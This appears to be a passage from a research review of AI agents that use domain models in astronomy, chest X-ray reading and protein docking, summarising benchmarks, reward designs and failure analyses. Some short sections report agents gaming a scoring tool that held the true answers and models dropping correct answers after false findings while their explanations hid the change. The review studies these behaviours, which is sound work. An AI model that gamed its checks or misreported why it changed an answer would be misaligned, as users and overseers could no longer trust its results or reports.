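Training can reduce this habit. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers made it call tools more as training went on. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct solutions with fewer calls, tool use fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by 3%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) instead trains a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it needs a tool. But neither method has to judge whether a domain model is any good, and that judgment is the main difficulty with AstroSage.

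Deciding case by case when to trust a domain model is harder still, and the chest X-ray agents in the next section have to do it for every image. Wang and Vemuri tried a rule that switched from the neural network to the neighbour lookup when most of a paper's neighbours had the same subject. The rule raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83 on the easiest papers but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.18 on the hardest, and did not improve it overall. They estimated that the best rule based on four common signals, such as the network's confidence, would achieve at most about a third of the gain from always choosing correctly.

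### Documentation and time

Information mattered most of the five settings for the Qwen agents. Wiedmann and colleagues measured each setting's effect as the difference between its best and worst mean G, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. On the three tasks where G is defined, the effect was 1.5 to 1.9 for information, 0.2 to 1.3 for the backbone model, and at most about 0.3 for any other setting. More information also made runs cheaper and faster, and made agents' predictions of their own scores more accurate.

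The redshift results show which information made the difference:

| Information in the prompt | Mean R², 5 minutes | Mean R², 20 minutes | Below the bar, 5 minutes | Below the bar, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | −0.429 | −0.713 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Name of the model | −0.514 | −0.516 | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| How to load and call it | −0.605 | −0.380 | 76.1% | 65.9% |
| Full recipe | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

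Telling agents the model's name helped little, since they nearly always found AstroCLIP on their own. Instructions for calling it helped more, but most runs still failed. Only the full recipe solved the problem, and with it every completed run matched the researchers' own score. Extra time helped only agents that knew how to call the model. Agents given no extra information did worse with 20 minutes than with 5, perhaps because they spent the time on a wrong approach.

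The recipe was unusually strong documentation because it contained working code for this exact task and followed the method that produced the reference score. An agent that copied it correctly was bound to match that score. Developers can't anticipate every use of a new model, but they can use the README to describe the preparation that applies to all uses and what happens without it, as the recipe did in two sentences. They can also put the preparation into a wrapper that accepts raw images, so that the agent can't leave it out. The AlphaGenome tools that Miao and colleagues built work this way, and the agent that had them outscored one that had only the code.

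On the astronomy questions, more documentation lowered the agents' accuracy. They averaged about 71% when they knew which model to use or how to call it, but 61.7% when they also had the full recipe for running AstroSage. The agents needed to know whether to use AstroSage, which the recipe didn't cover.

Published claims about a model may not answer that question either, because they go out of date. *AstroMLab 3* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024) reported that AstroSage-8B scored 80.9% on a different astronomy test, just ahead of the 80.4% scored by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Half a year later, *AstroMLab 4* (2025) reported 89.0% on the same test for a 70-billion-parameter successor. An agent that read only the 2024 paper might reasonably conclude that AstroSage-8B was as good as a leading general model. Few agents can have read the claim there, since they opened a link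 from AstroSage's README in only 5% of runs. A dated line in the README comparing the scores of AstroSage and a current general model on the same questions would be more likely to reach them, though Wiedmann and colleagues did not test this.

When Claude Sonnet 5 was the backbone model, time was the most important setting on all three tasks, with effects of 1.6 to 1.9, compared with 0.5 to 1.7 for information. The reason is unclear. Sonnet 5 spent 73% of its time waiting for code to run, but the smallest Qwen model spent 70%, and time mattered much less for the Qwen agents. Sonnet 5 also made fewer than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model, and about a fifth as many errors in those calls, yet it closed slightly less of the gap (0.83 compared with 0.87). An agent can therefore write code that runs without errors and still use the domain model badly.

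### Asking for checks and building them in

Telling agents to verify their answers had the smallest effect of all five settings, at 0.13 or less on each task. Wiedmann and colleagues used a language model to classify what agents did before they submitted. In about three quarters of runs with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model and Step-3.7-Flash, the agent checked only the format of its answer, such as whether the file had the right columns, so a file of useless redshifts would pass. The share of runs in which agents compared results with some kind of reference rose from 19% when the prompt did not mention checking to 22% when it told agents not to submit without convincing evidence.

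The scoring tool had a much larger effect. It roughly tripled the share of runs with a reference-based check, regardless of any verification instructions in the prompt. Part of this increase is automatic, because using the tool counts as such a check, but scores also improved. The mean G rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for the Qwen model and from 0.87 to 0.89 for Step-3.7-Flash. The agents also estimated their own scores much more accurately. The Qwen model's average cost per run on these tasks rose from about 25 to 36 cents.

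These gains are an upper bound on what a real check could achieve, because the tool compared the agent's answers with the correct ones, such as the redshifts of 20 galaxies, which someone who needed the agent's estimates wouldn't have. The tool also lets an agent improve its score without improving its method, by trying variations and keeping whichever scores best. To detect this, Wiedmann and colleagues looked for runs in which the agent called the tool at least five times and mostly edited files between calls without running any code. They found this pattern in 4.4% of runs, including some redshift runs with up to 111 calls. Excluding these runs barely changed the results. But an agent that tries two sound methods and keeps the better one also uses the correct answers to choose, and this test would not flag it.

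A realistic substitute is a validation set of examples with known answers, kept separate from the training data and from the examples the agent has to predict. For the astronomy questions, 20 examples would be enough, because the backbone model would get about 19 right and AstroSage about 13. This works only if the agent, or the code around it, tests both models.

Suitable data also exist for promoters. *DNABERT-2* (2023) splits one of its promoter datasets into groups of 4,904, 613 and 613 sequences. An agent can train a model on the large group, check it on one of the small groups, and then make predictions for the other.

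Redshift is harder. An agent could hide some of the catalogue's redshifts and predict them from the rest, but because the catalogue stores finished embeddings, this would test how the agent averages redshifts, not how it prepares images. The agent could get a good validation score and still submit useless estimates for the 20 new galaxies. To catch a preparation error, it would need a few raw images with their correct embeddings, which the model's developers could supply with the README. Without them, it could still check whether the 20 new embeddings differ from one another about as much as those in the catalogue do. If they are almost identical, the preparation has probably gone wrong.

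The code around the agent could run such checks before accepting a submission. It could also repeat the whole task and compare the answers, which doesn't require known correct answers. Among the configurations Wiedmann and colleagues tested, those with higher mean scores varied less between runs, so large disagreements are a reason to suspect the answers. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, since nearly all the astronomy runs made the same mistake of using AstroSage.

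## Chest X-ray agents: deciding which fallible model to believe

In the astronomy task, one choice was right for nearly every question. Chest X-rays are harder because no single image model is best for every patient. One model may recognise an enlarged heart but miss fluid around the lungs, while another does the reverse. An agent can ask several models the same question, but it must decide which to believe when their answers differ.

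Suppose two models each misread two of ten X-rays, but not the same two, so they disagree on four. An agent that always follows one model gets eight right, and an agent that flips a coin at each disagreement also averages eight. An agent that always picks the correct model gets all ten. The second model therefore helps only if the agent can tell from the image, the question or the answers which model to believe.

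### Choosing by description

Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues (2025) built an early agent of this kind, *MedRAX*. GPT-4o ran the agent's loop, and the tools included a classifier for 18 findings, two models that answer questions about an image, a model that writes reports, and others that outline organs or locate a finding. The agent relied only on written descriptions of the tools, so a developer could add or replace one without retraining anything.

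On ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 multiple-choice questions based on 675 published cases, MedRAX answered 63.1% correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 56.4%. The tools helped even though the two question-answering models among them were weak on their own, with CheXagent at 39.5% and LLaVA-Med at 28.7%. But on 380 two-choice questions about fine distinctions between similar findings, MedRAX scored 52.6%, barely above chance. It would have done better by always giving CheXagent's answer, since CheXagent alone scored 59.0%.

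Some tool failures are easy to spot. In an example from *Meissa* (2026), an agent using MedRAX's tools called CheXagent, which returned the words "the patient" over and over. The agent relied instead on its own reading of the image and another tool's report, and answered correctly. Two fluent answers that contradict each other are harder to handle. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that MedRAX sometimes struggles with such contradictions and has no robust way to measure uncertainty.

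### Learning which model to trust

In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent, TEA-CXA, to handle these contradictions. It was built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small language model that can also read images. Its two tools, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, both answer questions about medical images.

The agent was trained with reinforcement learning. It made several attempts at each question, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A correct final answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned up to 0.2. The prompt included an instruction to trust one tool at random when the two disagreed, so that different attempts would try both. Nobody had to label which tool was right, because the reward for the final answer supplied that information.

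The test used 618 multiple-choice questions from CheXbench, which combines three collections. Huai and colleagues split the questions into three parts and tested on each part after training on the other two (three-fold cross-validation). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The published percentages imply that the tools disagreed, with one of them right, on 174 questions. They also imply how often each tool was right on those questions.

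| System | All 618 questions | The 174 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu alone | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| MedGemma alone | 66.7 | 43.7 |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| MedRAX's method, same backbone and tools | 69.6 | 57.5 |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8 | 63.8 |

The untrained agent chose slightly worse than a rule of always believing Lingshu, which was right in 98 of the 174 disagreements. TEA-CXA chose a little better than that rule. It was right in 111 disagreements, or 63.8%, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points.

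Choosing better between the tools also explains only part of the gain. TEA-CXA answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu, with 13 of the 22 coming from questions on which the tools disagreed. At least nine of its correct answers must therefore have been to questions that both tools got wrong. Training probably improved the backbone's own reading of X-rays, since reinforcement learning without any tools raised the backbone's accuracy from 52.4% to 62.8%.

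In one example, Lingshu gave a detailed justification for a wrong answer, and MedGemma gave the right answer with no explanation. The untrained agent followed Lingshu, and TEA-CXA followed MedGemma. Huai and colleagues suggest that the extra detail swayed the untrained agent. One case can't establish that, but it is plausible. An agent with no record of the tools' past accuracy has little to go on except how convincing each answer looks, and a language model can write a detailed argument for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one.

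It is less clear how finely TEA-CXA learned to tell the tools apart. On OpenI, the largest of the three collections, the tools disagreed on 119 questions, and each was right on about half of them. TEA-CXA chose correctly on 67, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten. The training and test questions also came from the same three collections, so the experiment doesn't show whether what TEA-CXA learned about which tool to trust would hold at another hospital.

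### Rewarding an agent for overruling the majority

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, used six tools and tested the agent on X-rays from elsewhere. Their method, CSRL, trains the same backbone as TEA-CXA. The agent receives an X-ray and the name of a disease, calls some or all of the tools, and states a probability p that the disease is present. The true answer y is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The main part of the reward is the Brier reward:

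1 − (p − y)²

This formula encourages honest probabilities. If the chance of disease given everything the agent has seen is q, the expected reward for stating p is

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

The expected reward is highest when the agent's stated confidence p equals its probability q of being correct, because the slope with respect to p is 2(q − p). An agent that exaggerates its confidence therefore loses reward on average.

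The second part, the override reward, compares the agent with a majority vote of the tools it called. The agent gains 0.1 if it is right and the majority is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong and the majority is right. Otherwise this part is zero. The agent gets a further 0.1 for using the correct format.

Suppose three tools give probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the patient doesn't have the disease, and the agent gives 0.3. The Brier reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Two of the three tools are above 0.5, so the majority is wrong. The agent is below 0.5, so it earns the override bonus of 0.1, for a total of 1.01 before the format reward. If it had given the average of the three tools, about 0.57, it would have earned 0.68 and no bonus. But if the patient did have the disease, the agent would lose 0.1 for wrongly overruling the majority and earn only 0.51 − 0.1 = 0.41.

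Gan and colleagues prove that maximising the override reward also maximises the agent's advantage over the best single tool. The proof treats the majority's error rate as fixed, but the agent chooses which tools to call. In principle, it could earn more bonuses by calling tools that tend to be wrong together and then overruling them. The bonus is small compared with the Brier reward. The paper doesn't report whether the agent did this.

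The agent also needs practice on the minority of cases where its tools disagree. CSRL therefore samples training cases more often when the tools are closer to an even split between right and wrong. Removing this sampling lowered mean F1 on three test sets by 4.5 points, while removing the override reward lowered it by 1.9 points.

### How much better an agent could be

The case for an agent like CSRL rests on the gap between the best single tool and the best way of combining all of them. Gan and colleagues define it as

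gap = R(single) − R(policy)

R(single) is the average loss of the best tool when the agent uses it for every patient. R(policy) is the lowest average loss of any rule that uses the X-ray, the question and the tools' outputs. As with Eywa, the gap R(single) − R(policy) can't be negative, because always using the best tool's output is one such rule.

To show that the gap is large, Gan and colleagues report how often at least one tool is right, which rises steadily as they add tools. But this is the accuracy of a selector that already knows the diagnosis. It can be very high even when the tools are useless. If six tools each flip a coin to decide whether a disease is present, at least one is right with probability

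1 − (1/2)⁶ = 63/64 ≈ 98.4%

If half the patients have the disease and the X-ray gives no clue, a rule for choosing which tool to believe can't be right more than 50% of the time unless it is given the diagnosis. In practice, the rule has to work without the diagnosis, and we can't determine how accurate it will be by counting the tools' successes.

TEA-CXA scored 73.8%. A selector that knew the answers would have scored about 82.5% by choosing between Lingshu and MedGemma. Some of that 8.7-point gap may also be impossible for any agent to close.

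### Results at other hospitals

Gan and colleagues trained CSRL on two large collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested it on held-out images from both and on four other test sets. The table shows averages of their results, with accuracy in percent and F1 from 0 to 1. "Best tool per disease" is a rule that always uses the same tool for a given disease.

| Method | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, other test sets | F1, training hospitals | F1, other test sets |
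|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent alone | 79.7 | 56.2 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| CheXzero alone | 75.5 | 74.3 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Best tool per disease | 80.3 | 69.9 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Majority vote, ties count as no | 77.0 | 77.9 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| CSRL | 83.5 | 81.5 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

CheXagent was the most accurate single tool on data from the training hospitals and the least accurate elsewhere, which badly hurt the fixed rule's performance. On RSNA, a pneumonia test set, the rule and CheXagent both scored 49.2%, so the rule evidently used CheXagent for pneumonia. The other five tools scored between 68% and 72%. A majority vote, which involves no learned trust, did as well at the other hospitals as at the two training hospitals.

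CSRL kept most of its accuracy, which suggests that it learned something more flexible than a fixed preference for certain tools, but its lead over the majority vote shrank from about 6.5 points to 3.6. Calling several tools seems to have helped it stay accurate. When Gan and colleagues limited the agent to one tool, it scored 50.7% on the ChestX-ray14 test set, the same as CheXagent, but with three tools it scored 69.0%.

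The four outside test sets are less varied than they appear, because three of them (ChestX-ray14, NIH-Google and RSNA) use images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with different labels. Only VinDr-CXR comes from a separate source. One of the six tools was also trained on another version of the NIH data.

Accuracy can also mislead when most patients don't have the disease, because a model that nearly always predicts that the disease is absent will score well. On ChestX-ray14, the untrained backbone had higher accuracy than CSRL (72.2% compared with 66.4%) but found so few of the diseases that its F1 was 0.16. CSRL's F1 was 0.30, which is better but still low.

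The comparison also omits a version of the backbone trained by reinforcement learning without tools. Huai and colleagues included one, and it improved a good deal. Some of CSRL's advantage may therefore come from reading the image better rather than choosing better between tools.

### A false finding from a tool or a radiologist

In CSRL's training, the tools' mistakes occurred naturally. The pilot study *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* planted false findings instead. An agent first answered a yes-or-no question from a medical image alone, then answered again after receiving a finding that contradicted the correct answer. The study compared findings from an image analysis tool that the agent could call with findings in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

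The table shows how often four Claude models gave up an answer that had been correct.

| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned after tool's claim | Abandoned after radiologist's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Opus 5, which its vendor ranks highest of the four models, abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the claim came from a radiologist and in 1 of 13 when it came from a tool.

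The study used only 20 of a planned 251 questions, and all four models came from one company. It also can't show that the word "radiologist" caused the difference, because the tool's finding arrived as structured data that the agent had requested, while the radiologist's arrived as unrequested prose. The agent may have treated that prose as a statement from the user. Sonnet 5 also called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in the other seven. It gave up the correct answer in three of the eight cases where it did see the finding.

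An agent that resists the tool can't necessarily tell good findings from bad ones. Opus 5 gave the same answer to 16 of 18 questions whether the tool returned the correct finding or the false one. It mostly ignored the tool, even though it answered only 72.2% of questions correctly on its own, the lowest share of the four.

Yang and colleagues' arithmetic tests showed the opposite preference, for tool results over information in the prompt. An agent's preference may therefore depend on the task, the wording and how it receives the information.

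The agents' explanations did little to reveal the changes. A second language model classified the explanations from cases where an agent abandoned its answer, and found only two that mentioned a conflict with the claim. In one case, Opus 5 first described the patient's diaphragm as normally curved. After reading the radiologist's claim, it reported that the curve was gone and said its reading agreed with the radiologist's. A doctor who saw only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model had changed its answer. Code around the agent could make such changes visible by saving the agent's answer before it sees any tool output.

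Telling the models to verify automated findings against the image reduced the errors that three of the four made after a tool's claim. For Haiku 4.5, the error rate fell from 83.3% to 50.0%. The samples were too small to rule out chance.

A larger experiment with chest CT scans tested how false hints from a user, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification", affected findings. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to check a draft report with ten tools. When the agent's original finding was correct, it kept that finding despite a false hint in 83.7% of cases, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat, the model that writes the first draft. CT-Chat is a single model without tools, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having tools. When a hint did change a finding, the agent acknowledged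 the hint in its report or working notes in 37.0% of cases, while CT-Chat never did so in its reports.

### When the models agree and are wrong

A hospital could treat disagreement between models as a warning and send those cases to a radiologist. But agreement between models, like agreement between repeated runs, is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

Huai and colleagues' results on OpenI show how many errors can be missed by checking only the answers on which two models disagree. The questions have two possible answers, so if both models are wrong they must agree. The published percentages imply that Lingshu and MedGemma agreed on 261 of the 380 questions and were both wrong on 75 of those, or 29%. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on about 48 questions. A doctor who followed Lingshu and checked every disagreement would review 119 questions and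 could catch 60 of Lingshu's 135 errors, but would get no warning about the other 75.

Tools can make the same error because an image is hard for any model to interpret or because their training was similar. In MedRAX, for example, the classifier and the report writer were both trained on CheXpert, and the classifier and the model that locates findings were both trained on MIMIC-CXR. Labeling errors in either dataset could affect two tools at once.

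In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), a study of skin images, every model tested misclassified the same 823 images. Chance alone would produce between zero and about three such images. That calculation assumes all images are equally difficult, so it shows that the errors cluster but not whether ambiguous images or similar training caused this.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of language models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that more accurate models did so more. If image models behave the same way, they will have a larger proportion of their remaining errors in common as they improve. A model's similarity to others also doesn't show that it is accurate. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tested 18 public models on chest X-rays,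 and those whose internal representations most resembled the others' were not significantly more or less accurate.

CSRL has little opportunity to learn about shared errors, because its sampling gives low priority to cases in which all the tools are right or all are wrong. When six tools agree, an agent also can't tell directly whether they are all right or all wrong. It needs evidence that doesn't depend on the tools' answers, such as its own reading of the image, the patient's history or a check on whether a tool suits the image.

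*X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check the X-ray's view before giving the agent one of its measurements, the cardiothoracic ratio. This is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, and it can be misleading if the X-ray was taken from the front, because the heart then looks larger. The agent receives the ratio only if the view is suitable. The full system scored 71.7% on ChestAgentBench, compared with 63.1% for MedRAX, but much of that gain came from training the backbone. Adding the tools and measurements to the trained backbone raised its score from 67.4% to 71.7%.

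An agent can also report its uncertainty and leave the decision to a doctor. CSRL's probabilities could express that uncertainty, much as a prediction interval does for a numerical estimate, but only if they are well calibrated. The Brier reward encourages calibration during training. Gan and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no measure of calibration, either at the training hospitals or elsewhere.

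### What happens when a tool is updated

TEA-CXA and CSRL store what they learned about their tools in the backbone's weights, and that knowledge is about the tool versions they trained with. Gan and colleagues used a fixed set of tools and left changing sets to future work, and Huai and colleagues did not test a tool update either.

An update that raises a tool's average accuracy could still make an agent that uses it less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the questions are about enlarged hearts and half about fluid around the lungs. An agent has learned to use tool A for hearts and tool B for fluid, and each is right 90% of the time on its own subject. A new version of tool B then raises its accuracy on hearts from 60% to 85% but lowers its accuracy on fluid from 90% to 80%. Tool B's average rises from 75% to 82.5%, but the agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% because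 it still uses tool B only for fluid, and nothing in tool B's output would show that its accuracy had changed.

MedRAX avoids this problem because it doesn't learn which tools to trust, but it handles contradictions less well. A compromise is to store what the agent learns about its tools outside its weights. *EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a memory of past cases that records which tools it called, with what inputs, and how useful each call was. The agent looks up similar cases before choosing a tool for a new question. When a tool is updated, a developer could delete its old entries without retraining the agent. But the entries don't record the tool's version, so the agent will keep using them unless someone deletes them.

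The usefulness scores in EATS can also be biased. The agent's own backbone assigns them without access to the correct diagnosis, and one of the five criteria is whether the tool's output fits the agent's final answer. A tool that correctly contradicts a wrong answer will lose points on that criterion.

*Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) trains a separate selector for large sets of tools, including 17 models that detect disease and 19 that write reports. The selector works partly from a summary of how each model behaves, so an updated tool might need only a new summary. The selector could still need retraining if the tool changed a lot.

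Whatever the method, a hospital can keep using the old version of a tool until it has tested the new one on X-rays with known diagnoses. It should compare the results disease by disease, because in the example above the average rose while the accuracy the agent relied on fell. It should also test the agent as a whole. If the agent needs retraining, a smaller dataset may be enough. When CSRL was trained on a tenth of its data, its average accuracy on three test sets was only 2.8 points lower.

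## Protein structures and docking poses: confident predictions that break physical rules

An agent can test a predicted molecular structure against physical rules, even if nobody has measured the real structure, and without relying on agreement between models. Atoms can't overlap, bonds have known lengths, and electric charges are rarely stable in the water-free interior of a protein. A structure that breaks none of these rules may still be wrong.

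Agents that work on proteins and drugs mainly use two kinds of domain model. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 returns coordinates for a protein's atoms. A docking program takes a protein structure and a small molecule (the ligand) and returns several poses, which are candidate positions and shapes of the ligand in the protein. Some newer predictors, such as AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2, predict the protein and the ligand together. All of these models score their results, and an agent can easily misread a score as the probability that the result is right.

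### What the scores measure

AlphaFold2 gives every residue (each amino acid in the chain) a score called pLDDT. It is a prediction of another score, lDDT, which compares a structure with an experimental one through the distances between nearby atoms. lDDT is the average share of those distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å). If 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of the distances around a residue meet the four limits, its lDDT is

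(60 + 80 + 90 + 98)/4 = 82

AlphaFold2 has to estimate this number without the experimental structure. *Fold or flop*, a study of AlphaFold's predictions for whole sets of proteins, gives the usual bands for pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100: 90 or more is very high, 70 to 90 is high, 50 to 70 is low and below 50 is very low.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), from AlphaFold's developers, reported that pLDDT was well calibrated against the real lDDT on 10,215 protein chains kept out of training. The chains came from the public archive of experimental structures, where most proteins are natural or close variants of natural ones, so the result is little evidence of how well calibrated pLDDT is for a heavily altered sequence.

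pLDDT also covers only local accuracy. If a protein has two compact parts, both can have a high pLDDT while the angle between them is wrong. For complexes of several chains, AlphaFold returns a further score, ipTM, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how accurately the chains are placed relative to one another. It doesn't measure how strongly they bind. *Protein structure prediction powered by artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, warns that confidence scores such as pLDDT do not guarantee a correct binding site or a real interaction.

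A docking score estimates binding energy, and a more negative score means stronger predicted binding. AutoDock Vina and its variant Smina add up terms for contacts, hydrogen bonds and the ligand's flexibility, using weights fitted to measured binding strengths. Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill (2026) point out in *AgenticPosesRanker* that such sums neglect or only roughly approximate the rearrangement of water around the ligand and the freedom of movement the ligand loses when it binds.

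Researchers judge a pose by its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the ligand's position in a crystal structure. If dᵢ is the distance between atom i in the pose and the same atom in the crystal, and the ligand has N atoms apart from hydrogens, then

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)/N]

By convention, a pose with an RMSD below 2 Å counts as correct. Docking programs usually generate such a pose but often do not rank it first. On one standard test set that Khiari and colleagues cite, different programs generated a correct pose in 85% to 99% of cases but ranked one first in only 35% to 73%.

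### Charges in the core of a protein

Makhatadze's *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?* starts with a variant of the protein U1A that exists because of a miscommunication. Four of its residues have been replaced by ionizable ones, whose side chains can gain or lose a proton and so carry a charge. Ionizable residues normally sit on a protein's surface, because water stabilises charges and the core contains very little water.

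In the laboratory, the variant had at least twice as much helical structure as natural U1A. It also formed groups of three in solution, whereas natural U1A stays single. Makhatadze ran the sequence through the structure predictors AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold. All four predicted almost the natural structure, with backbones within 1 Å of the natural one, and placed two of the new ionizable residues completely inside the core.

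Makhatadze then generated thousands of sequences by altering up to all twelve core residues. Most of the predicted structures kept the natural fold with ionizable residues buried in it, though the proportion depended on the predictor. The same happened with acylphosphatase and the designed protein TOP7.

The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026), where Makhatadze works, every predictor's confidence scores were higher than its accuracy warranted. OmegaFold and ESMFold, which use only the sequence, produced fewer impossible structures than the other two but also did poorly with ionizable residues. An agent that accepts any structure above a fixed pLDDT could therefore accept some impossible structures.

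The evidence is strongest for the original U1A variant, because laboratory measurements directly contradict the prediction. For the thousands of other sequences, the evidence comes from physical principle and simulations. The principle has exceptions, since some enzymes have a charged residue in their interior, but such exceptions can't plausibly explain a core full of charged residues.

RPI attributes the errors to predictors following statistical patterns instead of the energetics of folding. That would also explain AlphaFold2's trouble with destabilising mutations, mentioned earlier. A sequence with a few changes still resembles its natural relatives, so the predictor returns their fold. The training data contain few sequences that fail to fold, because natural proteins have survived evolution.

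Charges also cause errors where two proteins meet. A leucine zipper is a pair of helices that wind around each other. *Assessing the validity of leucine zipper constructs predicted by AlphaFold* (2025) found that AlphaFold identifies the zipper regions accurately but doesn't detect when clashing charges make the pair improbable. AlphaFold2 can adjust its final structure with a physical force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms. But this adjustment only lowers the energy, so it stops at the nearest stable arrangement and can't separate helices that were wrongly paired.

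All four of Makhatadze's predictors are older than AlphaFold3, and newer models may do better. *AI‐Based Prediction of PROTAC‐ and Molecular Glue‐Mediated Ternary Complexes* (2026) tested AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 on complexes in which a small molecule holds two proteins together. Both were reasonably accurate on most complexes, with Boltz-2 slightly ahead. But a model can place a ligand correctly because its training data included similar complexes, without learning why the ligand binds. A more direct test is to alter the binding site until the ligand should no longer fit, and check whether the model still places it there.

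Other recent claims don't settle the question either. Scientific American reports that the research organisation Biohub considers its ESMFold2 better than AlphaFold3, but that claim is about overall performance. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* notes that such models return static images without the water and ions that surround a real protein. OpenFold3's developers hope to add water and movement. Anyone who connects a newer predictor to an agent could first test it on Makhatadze's U1A variant, for which the laboratory result is known.

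### An agent that ranks docking poses

Khiari and colleagues built AgenticPosesRanker to choose the best pose from a docking program's output. Code runs every tool on every pose in a fixed order, then GPT-5 reads all the results together and ranks the poses. Despite the system's name, it doesn't work in a loop. GPT-5 never chooses a tool or prepares an input, so the test isolates the last step of a tool call, using the output.

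Five of the tools measure physical properties:

- the contacts between ligand and protein, such as hydrogen bonds
- how deeply the ligand is buried in the protein
- strain, which is the energy it costs to bend the ligand into its pose
- clashes, where atoms of the ligand and the protein are too close together
- buried polar atoms of the ligand that have no partner in the protein

A sixth tool identifies the ligand, and three more derive summaries such as the overall quality of the contacts. A prompt of about 7,800 words explains the tools and sets priorities. GPT-5 must first rule out poses on the protein's surface, then compare the quality of the contacts, then their number, and use the other measurements to break ties.

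The test covered ten protein–ligand pairs with 162 poses, all from Smina. Smina had given the best score to the most accurate pose in five of the pairs and to a less accurate pose in the other five, so its accuracy was 50% by design. The agent also got five of the ten right, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%.

The table gives each target with its code in the archive of experimental structures. The ranks are Smina's, which the agent did not see.

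| Target | Poses | Rank of the best pose | Rank of the agent's choice | RMSD of the best pose (Å) | RMSD of the agent's choice (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 lysozyme (185L) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Estrogen receptor (1ERR) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ABL1 kinase (2HYY) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coagulation factor Xa (2P16) | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Carbonic anhydrase 2 (3HS4) | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 | 5.28 |
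| HIV-1 protease (3OXC) | 19 | 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| FKBP5 (4JFL) | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1.76 | 3.27 |
| Carbonic anhydrase 2 (4MLT) | 20 | 7 | 1 | 1.16 | 3.13 |
| Acetylcholinesterase (2HA6) | 20 | 19 | 3 | 1.89 | 4.72 |
| HIV-1 protease (4ZLS) | 20 | 20 | 8 | 1.97 | 5.92 |

The agent corrected one of Smina's five errors and introduced one of its own. The correction, for 3OXC, was a large one. Smina's favourite pose had the ligand backwards in the binding channel, with an RMSD of 11 Å, and the agent's choice was within 0.63 Å. But a single correction is weak evidence of skill. Someone who picked poses at random for the five targets that Smina got wrong would find at least one best pose with probability

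1 − (18/19) × (19/20)⁴ ≈ 0.23

Khiari and colleagues emphasise that the agent did much better overall than random choice, which has an expected accuracy of 7.7%. But Smina, the alternative a chemist would use, beats random choice by just as much. All five of the agent's wrong choices were more than 3 Å from the crystal structure, so none was a near miss. For three of those five targets, the agent also passed over other poses whose RMSD was within 1 Å of the best pose's.

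The agent's choices also followed Smina's ranking closely. Nine of the ten were among Smina's top three, although the poses had been given random-looking names so that GPT-5 couldn't infer the ranking. One explanation is that the tools measure much the same things as Smina's score, such as contacts and flexibility. Another is the order of the poses in the prompt, which was the same in every run. Language models tend to favour items at certain positions in a list, and Khiari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. Shuffling the poses and repeating the ranking would show how much the order matters. The researchers also can't rule out that they refined the prompt on some of the ten targets, which would make the result look better than it is.

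### A wrong choice that the tools could not expose

The agent introduced only one new error, on target 3HS4, and it was also the agent's largest gap from the best available pose. Smina had ranked the best of the 20 poses first, but the agent chose the second-ranked pose, which was 5.28 Å from the crystal structure, 4.32 Å worse than the best.

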